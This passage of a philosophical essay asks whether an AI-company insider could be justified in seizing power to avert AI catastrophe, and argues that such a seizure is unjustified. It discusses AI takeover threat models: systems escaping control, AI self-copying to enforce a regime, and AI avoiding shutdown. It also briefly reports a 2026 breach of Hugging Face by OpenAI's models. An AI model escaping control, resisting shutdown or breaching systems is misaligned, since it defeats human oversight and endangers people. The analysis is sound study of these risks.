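| Simple average, 25.5% | 0.102 | Barely passes | Fails |
| Agreed figure, 10% | 0.04 | Fails | Fails |
| Pooled by odds, 9.1% | About 0.037 | Fails | Fails |
| B's 1% | 0.004 | Fails | Fails |

On these numbers, the exact chance of extinction matters. The seizure passes at 50% if rights get no extra weight, but fails at 10%. Restoring the 64% wouldn't change the result at the agreed 10%, because the reduction would still be only 0.064. But these numbers are invented, and a defender of the necessity claim can fairly ask what happens if they are wrong.

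### Every number is in dispute

Using A's 50% for $p$ favors the case for seizure, because it assumes that the best lawful course would not reduce the risk at all. Suppose publishing the test results and pressing regulators to act would reduce the risk to 35%, while a seizure would reduce it to 30%. The seizure would then improve on the lawful course by only 5 percentage points, and the necessity claim would fail even if A was right about the original danger.

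A problem with threshold theories is that someone who falls just short of the threshold might be able to cross it by putting more people in danger. An insider could similarly keep results from regulators and then point out that the regulators had done nothing. The condition blocks this as long as $p$ is the risk under the best lawful course that was open to A, rather than the one A tried.

The value of $q$ is at least as uncertain. Taking over one company or country would leave rival projects running elsewhere. Those rivals might cut safety work to avoid falling behind a group that had just shown it was willing to use force. A government might also use force to reverse the seizure, and the fighting could spread. If the attempt raised the overall risk, $q$ would be higher than $p$, and the seizure would be unjustified whatever anyone thought about rights.

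A seizure that relied on advanced AI would have another problem, which is that it would be most likely to work when it was least needed. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that the company's systems will escape human control. If they are going to, a group relying on them has only a 20% chance of taking control and keeping it. If they aren't, it has a 90% chance. The seizure would succeed 55% of the time overall, which sounds promising, but most of those successes would come in cases where there was no catastrophe to prevent. The reduction in risk would be only

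$$0.5\times 0.2=0.10,$$

which isn't enough to pass even at $k=1$. This objection is weaker against a seizure meant only to switch the systems off, which might not depend on them at all.

A's case is strongest on $L$. Suppose the seizure would be brief, its leaders would certainly give up power afterwards, and it would kill a million people. That would be terrible, but a million is about one in 8,000 of the people alive, so $L$ would be roughly 0.000125. Even using B's 1%, the reduction of 0.004 is 32 times as large. The seizure would pass unless $k$ was 32 or more, and whether A or B was right about the danger would matter little. If A could guarantee that a seizure would be limited and temporary, the argument from enormous stakes would be very hard to reject on grounds of probability alone.

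But $L$ is an *expected* harm, so it has to include the chance that the new rulers never give up power. If permanent tyranny is about as bad as extinction, a 0.4% chance of it cancels the benefit on B's figures. On the agreed 10%, a 4% chance cancels it. A would therefore have to be more than 96% sure that the seizure wouldn't end in permanent tyranny, even without giving extra weight to rights or counting any other harm.

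Counting future people doesn't shift the comparison in A's favour, because they would have to live under the tyranny. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine governments combining into a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but locks in authoritarian control, which lowers the value of all future civilisation by 5%. The benefit is 0.01 and the harm is 0.05, so the change fails even at $k=1$. Multiplying the number of future people by a million would multiply both the benefit and the harm by a million, so the harm would still be five times the benefit.

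They criticise Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the good of all should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Even that rule may not help A, because an existential catastrophe includes any drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential, and a bad enough tyranny would be such a loss.

MacAskill and Assadi also explain how temporary rule might become permanent. A dictator could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and might by then have AI that could enforce the regime indefinitely. Such AI could store copies of itself in many places and check them against the original, so its loyalties wouldn't drift over the generations as people's do. A dictator's promise to step down would be less credible if nobody else could enforce it.

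A's own pessimism also weakens the appeal to future lives. An essay on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog describes a model in which removing a fraction $f$ of this century's existential risk is worth

$$\frac{f\,v}{r},$$

where $v$ is the value of a century and $r$ is the risk per century. If $r$ is 20%, then removing all of this century's risk is worth at most five centuries. That is a lot, but it's nowhere near $10^{16}$ lives, because if the danger keeps returning, humanity probably won't last long enough for those lives to exist. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, similarly sets out to show that people have inflated the value of reducing existential risk.

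A can answer that AI is a one-off danger and that the future will be fairly safe once humanity gets past it. This is reasonable, but it commits A to a seizure that ends the danger for good. The old competition might resume if A's group handed back power after a year, but staying until nobody could ever build a dangerous system might take decades. A short seizure keeps $L$ low, but a long one may be needed to keep $q$ low, and it is hard to see how A could be confident that both would be low.

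No calculation can determine $k$. Someone might think torturing an innocent person is wrong if it would save two lives but permissible if it would save a thousand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, nobody has a convincing explanation of why the threshold should be a thousand and not 900. If $k$ were 100, $L$ would have to be below 0.002 for a seizure to pass even using A's estimate of 50%. A might argue for a much lower $k$ because, unlike the person the trolley kills, the people whose rights A infringed would be among those saved. That seems a good reason for a lower $k$, though some of them would rather take a 1% risk than live under A.

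### Would human rule be better than AI rule?

Premise 5 assumes that rule by A's group would be much less bad than what it prevented. That isn't obvious if the feared catastrophe is an AI takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma: AI that pursues its own goals might dominate humanity, while AI that reliably obeys people would give its controllers more power than anyone has ever had, and plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power."

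Tom Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, where he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He also expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed, and thinks they might be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of an AI. And an AI capable of taking over would probably be too competent to make some of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might.

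Davidson gives several arguments against his own conclusion. An AI that had taken over would not be a typical AI either. Its takeover would mean that attempts to make it safe had failed, and its values might have gone wrong too. People know roughly what other people care about, such as friendship, love and games, but nobody knows what future systems will value. Today's systems may also be a poor guide to future ones, which developers may train mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done. Such a system might use the future for something of hardly any value to people. A human ruler might behave better once secure, since much of what bad people do is meant to get or keep power.

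Davidson's replies depend a good deal on how well alignment is going. He thinks AI will probably learn recognisably human concepts and mostly good goals, and that failing to make a system accept human control is only moderate evidence that its goals are bad. Someone as worried as A would probably reject both claims. Davidson is also comparing AI takeover with human takeover, and an AI takeover needn't kill everyone. If A's 50% is the chance that all humans die, A has a better case for preferring human rule, because people living under a tyrant might one day overthrow the tyrant.

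Seth Herd is much more hopeful about human rulers. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he argues that most people feel more goodwill than malice, and that past rulers did most of their harm through greed, ignorance and fear of losing power. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have plenty of everything, good advice and no rivals, and might improve over the decades. Herd puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1% to 10%, but says he is very uncertain.

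One reader of the debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* asked Herd, who took part in it, to imagine a three-year-old who gets anything they ask for and faces only the difficulties they request. The child would be perfectly secure but probably wouldn't grow into a good adult. The reader thought comfort makes people complacent and moral progress often comes from hardship nobody chose. Both sides are speculating, since nobody has ever held this kind of power.

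If Herd is right and each of his very bad outcomes is about as bad as extinction, they contribute between 0.01 and 0.1 to $L$. At the agreed 10%, a seizure removes 0.04 of risk, so it passes at the bottom of that range and fails at the top. Even an optimist's figures don't settle whether a seizure passes, and they leave out the harm done in taking power. Herd compares concentrated control of superintelligence with giving it to almost everyone, but he doesn't recommend a coup, and he says slowing down or pausing would be better than either if people could manage it.

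If Davidson is right, a lasting human takeover is at least as bad as the AI takeover it prevents. A seizure with a 20% chance of becoming permanent would then have an $L$ of at least 0.2, which would cancel the whole benefit even if A's 50% estimate is correct.

### Do these probabilities mean anything?

A critic might reject this arithmetic because the numbers lack an empirical basis. Gold contrasts forecasts of extinction with epidemiologists' forecasts during the Covid pandemic. The epidemiologists had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms, whereas a figure such as Hubinger's comes mostly from judgement. Gold accepts that putting numbers on uncertain beliefs can help people compare and update them, but objects to presenting the numbers as if they were expert measurements.

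This criticism weakens the case for seizing control more than the case for worrying about AI. Gold thinks people can and should warn about the dangers without giving a probability. That seems right, because a warning does so little harm that almost any serious possibility of disaster would justify it. Someone who proposes to seize control has to show that the reduction in risk outweighs a very large harm. A can't show this if nobody can say even roughly how large either is. B can't defend the 1% either, because it has no better data behind it than A's 50%.

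However, someone who refuses to estimate the probability still has to decide what to do, because waiting is also a choice. A needs a way to act on evidence too weak to support a single estimate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses two coins to illustrate the difference between thin and solid evidence. The first coin landed heads in about 50 of a hundred tosses. Nobody knows anything about the second, which may be heavily biased. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems reasonable for both, but only the first coin's tosses provide evidence for it. Many people would rather bet on the first coin.

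Some philosophers would therefore represent a belief about the unknown coin by a *set* of probabilities instead of one. Joyce, who defends this view, pictures the set as a committee in the person's head, where each member has a definite opinion. The idea suits A and B well. Some philosophers hold that peers who disagree should adopt a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 50%.

The range can't be as wide as possible. Someone whose estimates run from 0 to 1 can't learn from new evidence, because however strong it is, their updated estimates will still run from 0 to 1. So A has to exclude some estimates as unreasonable, and people will disagree about which. An insider could make a seizure look more justified by excluding every estimate below 30%.

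### Three ways to act on a range

Suppose A settles on a range of 1% to 50% for the chance of extinction. As before, a seizure removes 40% of the risk, $L$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 1. The seizure is better than the lawful course by 0.10 at the top of the range and worse by 0.096 at the bottom. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares six rules for such choices. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) examines three, all of which reject an option if some other option does better on every estimate. Here the estimates favour different options, so it matters which rule A uses.

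A could pick one best estimate from the range and act on it. This is simple and treats seizing and not seizing evenhandedly. But the result would then depend on A's choice of formula and on tiny changes in a guessed value, which hardly anyone would want for a decision about who governs a country. One formula for combining the two opinions gives 25.5%, at which the seizure passes by only 0.002, and another gives 9.1%, at which it clearly fails. If $L$ were 0.103 instead of 0.1, the seizure would fail at 25.5% as well.

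Another rule is *maximality*, which *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains. It permits a person to choose any option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. A's estimates conflict about which option is better, so A may seize control or refrain. This is awkward for critics of the necessity claim, because A's range of estimates doesn't rule a seizure out.

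The rule treats the two options alike, though most people don't. Normally only someone who wants to infringe other people's rights has to justify their choice. A stricter rule would allow a seizure only if *every* reasonable estimate supported it. With these numbers, the lowest reasonable estimate would have to be above 25% if $k$ is 1, and above 75% if $k$ is 3. B's 1%, if it is a reasonable estimate, would therefore be enough to forbid the seizure.

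The stricter rule gives the least worried reasonable person a veto, which would be dangerous as a general policy. Elga has a related objection to imprecise probabilities. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and one bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, while a second does the reverse. Each bet alone is bad on some estimates of the bias, so someone who insisted on unanimity would refuse both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. A government that demanded unanimity for every safety measure might likewise reject several that together would certainly help. Other philosophers have found a rule for imprecise probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged, but his example is still a good reason to limit the unanimity rule to acts that are coercive and hard to undo. Ordinary regulation can go ahead on weaker support because a later government can repeal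 it.

A might prefer to be guided by the worst case. The rule known as *Γ-maximin* (gamma-maximin) works out how badly each option does on the estimate least favourable to it, then chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. For the lawful course, the worst estimate is a 50% chance of catastrophe, giving an expected harm of 0.5. For the seizure it is

$$0.6\times 0.5+0.1=0.4.$$

The rule therefore recommends the seizure, even though A has accepted that B's 1% may be right. This is the most precise version of A's thought that it's better to be safe than sorry when extinction is at stake. At $k=3$, the seizure's worst result rises to 0.6, and the rule recommends against seizing control.

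Even at $k=1$, the result depends on A being cautious about AI but confident about the seizure. The calculation used a range for the danger from AI but single figures for $L$ and for the share of the risk that a seizure would remove. If reasonable estimates of $L$ run from 0.01 to 0.5, the seizure's worst result is 0.8, far worse than the lawful course. If one reasonable possibility is that a seizure wouldn't reduce the risk at all, its worst result is 0.6 even with $L$ at 0.1. For the worst-case rule to favor a seizure, A would have to rule out such possibilities, and there is less evidence available about how a seizure would turn out than about AI.

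## Why does it matter that several insiders could each act alone?

If A could seize control, other people at the leading AI companies may be able to as well. Each would form their own view of the danger, the lawful remedies and what a seizure would achieve, and only one of them would have to act. A mistaken seizure is therefore more likely than A might suppose by considering only A's own decision, even if everyone is careful and nobody wants power.

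### The most mistaken person acts

Suppose that seizing control would in fact be wrong, and that 20 insiders could each attempt it. They all think the question through independently, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a seizure is justified. The chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

With 100 insiders, it is over 99%.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

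Their model has $N$ people who each estimate the value $V$ of an act to the world. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low, and people act if their own estimate is above zero. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is below $x$. If the act is harmful, so that $V$ is negative, each person correctly refrains with probability $F(-V)$, and the probability that somebody acts is

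$$P=1-F(-V)^N.$$

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1. One person would wrongly act about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person wrongly acts rises to about 50% with four people and about 97% with 20.

The average of the 20 estimates would probably be close to the truth, but the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. In this example, the highest estimate is on average about 1.9 standard deviations too high. The same effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

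When several insiders could each act alone, the one who seizes control is likely to be unusually worried about AI, unusually pessimistic about governments, or unusually confident of using power well. If only one of 20 insiders thinks a seizure is justified, that insider should suspect that they are mistaken.

The 64% is probably too high for real insiders, because people who read the same papers and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistaken seizure would stay at 5%, but none of the 20 would object to the seizure.

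A can fairly point out that AI developers have the same problem. If building a superintelligence would be disastrous, it takes only one overconfident company to build it, however cautious the others are. This supports premise 1, that catastrophe is likely. It is also a good argument for a joint decision that binds every company, but one insider seizing control would not be a joint decision. Another insider might try to seize control back. Bostrom and colleagues warn that people who can undo each other's acts may end up in a wasteful tug of war.

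Having many people who can act alone is an advantage when others can reject what they produce. If 20 teams each have a 5% chance of solving the alignment problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the flipside of the curse, because if one state finds a solution and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it.

### Keeping a belief without acting on it

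Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for groups whose members are acting for the common good and could each act alone. Each member should become less likely to act, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. The principle also applies when each member could block something, as countries with a veto can. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it.

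In *collective deliberation*, people share their evidence and reasoning in the hope of agreeing. This is the obvious first step, but people often still disagree after hearing everything, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share.

In the *meta-rationality* model, people adjust their own estimates of an act's value, as sensible bidders do at an auction. They ask what the act would be worth if theirs were the most favourable estimate. In one version of the model, where good and bad acts are equally likely beforehand, a person who is the only one able to act can do so on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54. If four could, the threshold rises to 1.

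*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this reasoning further. Suppose five scientists are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each one's private impression of whether that would be good is right 75% of the time. A scientist who favours publishing realises that the choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others are simply following their impressions, their silence means that all four think publication would be harmful. The chance that it would be good is then

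$$\frac{1}{1+3^{3}}\approx 0.036,$$

so the scientist should stay silent. But if everyone reasons like this, silence no longer reveals what anyone thinks, and publishing looks attractive again. The post shows that one stable solution is for people to act at random. With 15 scientists, each one who has a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time. On those figures a harmful paper still comes out about 43% of the time, whereas a majority vote would approve it less than 2% of the time.

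A can similarly ask why nobody else has seized control if doing so is justified. Others may have considered it and decided it was wrong, which is evidence against A. Or they may have been afraid of prison or had no opportunity, which is little evidence about whether A is right.

Under *moral deference*, people keep their own opinions but let the group, or somebody with authority, decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, because it would no longer matter how many others were mistaken. Under more sensible rules, people would obey existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve.

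This is a problem for an insider who relies on a steadfast view. Even if A may reasonably keep a credence of 50% after hearing B's objections, A may still have to hold back. A rule that lets confident insiders act also lets mistaken ones act, because they feel just as confident. If at least three of the 20 insiders had to reach the same conclusion independently before anyone acted, the chance of a mistaken seizure would fall from 64% to about 8%. If 11 had to, it would be less than one in a billion. Two friends who already share A's fears wouldn't count, because their agreement wouldn't be independent.

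The restraint has a cost, because a majority could also block a seizure that was justified. Suppose each insider has a 60% chance of recognising a justified seizure. A majority of the 20 would then approve it only about 75.5% of the time, while if everyone could act alone, somebody almost certainly would. Let $r$ be the fraction of possible seizures that are justified. If a wrongful seizure does as much harm as a justified one prevents, letting everyone act alone is the better policy only if

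$$0.245\,r>0.64\,(1-r),$$

which requires $r$ to be above about 72%. If a justified seizure prevents ten times as much harm as a wrongful one does, the figure falls to about 21%. Someone who thinks seizures of power are often justified, and rarely very harmful, therefore has a reason to reject the majority rule. But it would be hard to defend even the 21%, given how people who take power usually use it.

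It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could each carry out a project. Two of them favour it, but nearly all of the millions it would affect are opposed. They suggest it may be morally better to count the views of everyone affected. They also note that some people are unable to act only because they decided long ago that the act would be wrong and never prepared for it. A vote among people able to seize control of an AI company would leave out everyone who had avoided such a position for that reason. The voters would also have grounds to exclude any insider who would respect the result only if they won.

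Obeying existing institutions also has a weakness when several countries are involved. If each country sets its own rules, the most permissive one may decide for everybody, which supports A's doubts about relying on a single government. One remedy is to create a new way of deciding together. American microbiologists, insiders worried about their own work, did this in 1974 without taking control of anyone. They agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they had discussed the risks, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

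### Do lone dissenters do more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US involvement in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought they should stay secret, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

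In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) say the principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the sun. They call this "embarrassing for our argumentation." *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, adds the examples of Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of punishment, and that a further principle of conformity would only slow progress.

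As with Challenger, people may mostly remember the dissenters who were right. Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm, and they destroyed large areas of farmland. Humanity may also have been lucky. But Bostrom and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the unilateralist's curse was beneficial because it offset an excessive respect for authority. If that respect is still too strong, removing the curse alone could make matters worse.

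Petrov, Semmelweis, Tubman, Schindler and Ellsberg are poor precedents for seizing control, because none of them took power over a public that had not agreed to it. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Assessing such warnings was his job, and his decision made a drastic response less likely. Semmelweis had doctors in a maternity ward wash their hands, and anyone could count the deaths before and after. Tubman and Schindler rescued people from regimes that had taken away nearly all their rights. Ellsberg gave voters information their government had hidden about the Vietnam War, and left the decision about the war to those entitled to make it.

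A defender of the necessity claim could offer Portugal as a better precedent. Army officers overthrew a long-standing dictatorship there in 1974, and the country held free elections a year later. So a seizure of power can turn out well. But the officers removed a government that didn't let people choose their rulers, whereas an insider who took over a democracy would take that choice away.

Joseph Rotblat's case is closer to A's. In 1939 this Polish physicist realised that uranium might make a bomb of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on one and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. His fear was reasonable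 and he broke no law, but he couldn't undo the effects of telling his colleagues.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks society often keeps the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three descriptions.

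Seizing control has no equivalent of the later stages of drug testing, because nobody could overrule A afterwards.

The principle can also protect wrongdoers. In an example from the 2013 paper, each boss of a criminal cartel can destroy it by withdrawing, and the public is better off if they don't wait for the others to agree. Similarly, an insider whose colleagues were planning a coup should not defer to most of them. Counting everyone a coup would affect, not only the plotters, avoids this result. It also gives a lone insider a much stronger case for exposing a plot than for starting one.

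One reader of the LessWrong post suggested the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." Dissenters are useful because they notice what others have missed, and they can do that without having the final say.

### Must A try to persuade people first?

If A must defer, A can still try to change what the group thinks. This would be worth doing even without the curse, because A might learn something before taking an irreversible step. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD calls the benefit of keeping a choice open in this way *quasi-option value*. It arises when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

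A rough calculation shows how much this could be worth to A. On the earlier figures, with no extra weight for rights, seizing control beats the lawful course by 0.10 if the five-year risk is 50% and does worse by 0.096 if it is 1%. If A thinks the two equally likely, the average gain is

$$\frac{0.10-0.096}{2}=0.002.$$

Suppose a six-month inquiry would show which figure is right, and A would seize control afterwards only if the 50% figure was right. If it is, there is a 7% chance the catastrophe will happen during the inquiry. Even so, the average gain from waiting is about 0.04, or 20 times the gain from acting at once. No real inquiry would be so conclusive, but the average gain from one with a 10% chance of settling the question would still be about 0.004, twice the gain from acting at once.

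If A were certain that the 50% figure was right, waiting six months for the inquiry would only reduce the gain from 0.10 to 0.08. But A would need very good grounds for that certainty, and refusing to check would not provide them.

An untried chance to persuade people also counts directly against necessity. Premise 3 is that nothing lawful or milder would prevent the catastrophe, but A can't know that colleagues, directors and regulators would ignore evidence A has never shown them. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance of persuading them to act effectively. That is low, but A gave the seizure only a 32% chance of achieving its purpose, and persuasion doesn't require coercing anyone. A should at least try persuasion first, with the evidence and a clear request, because A would learn little about whether it could work from vaguely expressing concern.

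A may reply that time has run out, which is sometimes a good answer. Nobody has to consult the neighbours before pulling a child out of the road. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) describes a common argument for waiting, which is that an act is irreversible and people who don't take it now can still take it later. If today is A's last opportunity, the second premise is false.

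The unilateralist's curse also applies to deadlines. Suppose 20 insiders each estimate the last date on which a seizure could still work, and their errors are independent and typically about two years in either direction. The earliest estimate will on average be about 3.7 years too early, and the person who made it will be the first to conclude that there is no time left for discussion. Someone who has worried about AI for years must also explain why they didn't use that time to persuade people.

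Another reply is that disclosure would defeat the plan, because if A told colleagues about an intended seizure, somebody would stop it. This may be true, but A can reveal the danger without revealing that intention. Colleagues can examine a test result, and regulators can decide whether to act on it, without knowing what A would do if they refused. People can also openly discuss whether seizing control could ever be justified.

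A's plan must stay secret because people entitled to stop it would do so if they knew, which is good evidence of how they would vote. Secrecy alone doesn't show that others would object, since people also hide a surprise party from a guest who will probably be delighted. The working paper by Bostrom and colleagues suggests handling information that is too dangerous to share by imagining that people knew it and asking whether a majority would then approve. But A would have to conduct this imaginary vote alone, and could easily overestimate how many people would agree. The safety leaders who wanted more work on preventing takeovers by people would be unlikely to support A's plan.

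### When sceptics and worried experts tried to settle it

The best evidence on how much A could expect from talking to B comes from a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds.

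The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 were researchers concerned about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, when each person had to summarise the other's view. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, here meaning questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers might change people's forecasts.

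The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse so severe that the human population would stay tiny or extremely poor for a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. The range in the last column also shows how the curse would work. If any of the concerned participants could have acted alone, someone with a forecast near 55% would probably have made the decision, although the typical member of the group said 20%.

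Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also mostly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

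Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to many large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The sceptics were also more suspicious of long theoretical arguments. One of the questions most likely to narrow the gap was whether independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of it.

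Other studies suggest that this wasn't an unlucky choice of participants. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Scholars in other fields seem somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

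Given these results, it would be unreasonable to require A to persuade B before doing anything drastic, even if A has a duty to try. Careful people can argue for 80 hours and still be far apart. But A also can't excuse acting alone by assuming that B would agree after hearing the arguments properly. Sceptics heard them from well-informed people, understood them and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

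The study was small, its organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the AI systems of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have seen at the time. If A has a result of that kind from an unreleased model, showing it to B might achieve more than another month of argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists, suggests that disputes about AI risk are mainly about causes and predictions rather than morality. New evidence should therefore be able to reduce them.

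A may not need B to accept the 50% forecast. Several of the sceptics thought even their own low estimates were worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high." Someone who thinks that could support strict safety laws without raising their estimate towards A's.

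## Does acting on a disputed estimate wrong those who reject it?

Suppose B is wrong, and A has correctly judged that the evidence supports a 50% chance of catastrophe. A's belief is then justified despite the disagreement, and A's reasons for acting may still hold, but A could still lack the right to decide for everyone else. If so, people who reject the estimate have a complaint against A that doesn't depend on who is right.

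### "What makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to rule. He calls the inference from one to the other the *expert/boss fallacy* and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon needs the patient's consent as well as skill, but most people have never consented to their government. Its authority therefore needs another basis, and Estlund denies that expertise alone can provide it. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he likewise argues that merely knowing better what to do can't justify coercing somebody else.

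Estlund illustrates this with religion. Suppose one religion is true, so its followers know what the law should be. If knowledge conferred authority, they would be entitled to rule everyone else, including sincere people who see no sign that the believers know anything special. Estlund thinks those people's doubts keep the believers' expertise from giving them authority. Even if the pope could speak directly with God, it wouldn't follow that Catholics could coerce atheists based on Catholic doctrine.

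Not every doubt has this effect, because Estlund requires only that a justification for political power be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. Crazy or vicious views don't qualify, so a racist's objection to equal rights has no weight. A view can be mistaken and still qualify, though. Estlund leaves the exact list of disqualifying faults open, but B, who is well informed and has thought carefully, would qualify on any plausible version.

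So would most of the public, whose position is worse than B's. B has seen the evidence and read it differently, while the public mostly haven't seen it, sometimes because A's company has kept it secret, so A can hardly blame them for their ignorance. *Authority and Expertise* rejects rule by experts without relying on Estlund's requirement. An expert's authority is supposed to make up for other people's poor judgement, so it is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't raise very similar problems. People who can't judge the danger from AI probably can't judge which insider to obey either.

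A might reply that it would be wrong for people to refuse leadership that could save their lives. Estlund has some sympathy with this kind of argument. Suppose a friend who has often helped you needs help cleaning out a garage, and it would be wrong to refuse to work under the friend's direction. Estlund thinks you are then obliged to follow the friend's instructions even if you refuse. But the friend still has no right to force you to work, just as someone who wrongly refuses to lend a car still has the right to keep it. So a duty to follow A would not give A a right to coerce anyone. It is also doubtful that people do wrong by refusing to follow someone whose evidence they have never seen.

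### Acting together while disagreeing

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks politics exists because people need "a common framework or decision or course of action" but disagree about what it should be (quoted in Latham-Gambi, *The Circumstances of Politics*). People can disagree about the meaning of *Hamlet* forever because nobody needs a shared answer, but they can't each have their own policy on whether companies may build superintelligence.

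In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that people in this position need a way of deciding that both sides can accept as legitimate and that settles their dispute instead of restarting it. He therefore rejects the rule that a legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights, because people disagree about which decisions violate them. The rule "the government decides, unless its decision will lead to catastrophe" has the same flaw, because A and B would disagree about when the exception applies.

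Waldron also separates reasons for wanting a good decision from reasons for letting a particular person make it. For example, a parent is entitled to decide whether to discipline their child on a bus, even if another passenger would decide better. In politics, equality is an important reason of the second kind. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), Eisgruber, who accepts only part of Waldron's case, quotes Waldron's view that giving votes equal weight is "a way of respecting persons." B's judgement would still count if B argued against A's position and lost a fair vote, but not if A seized control.

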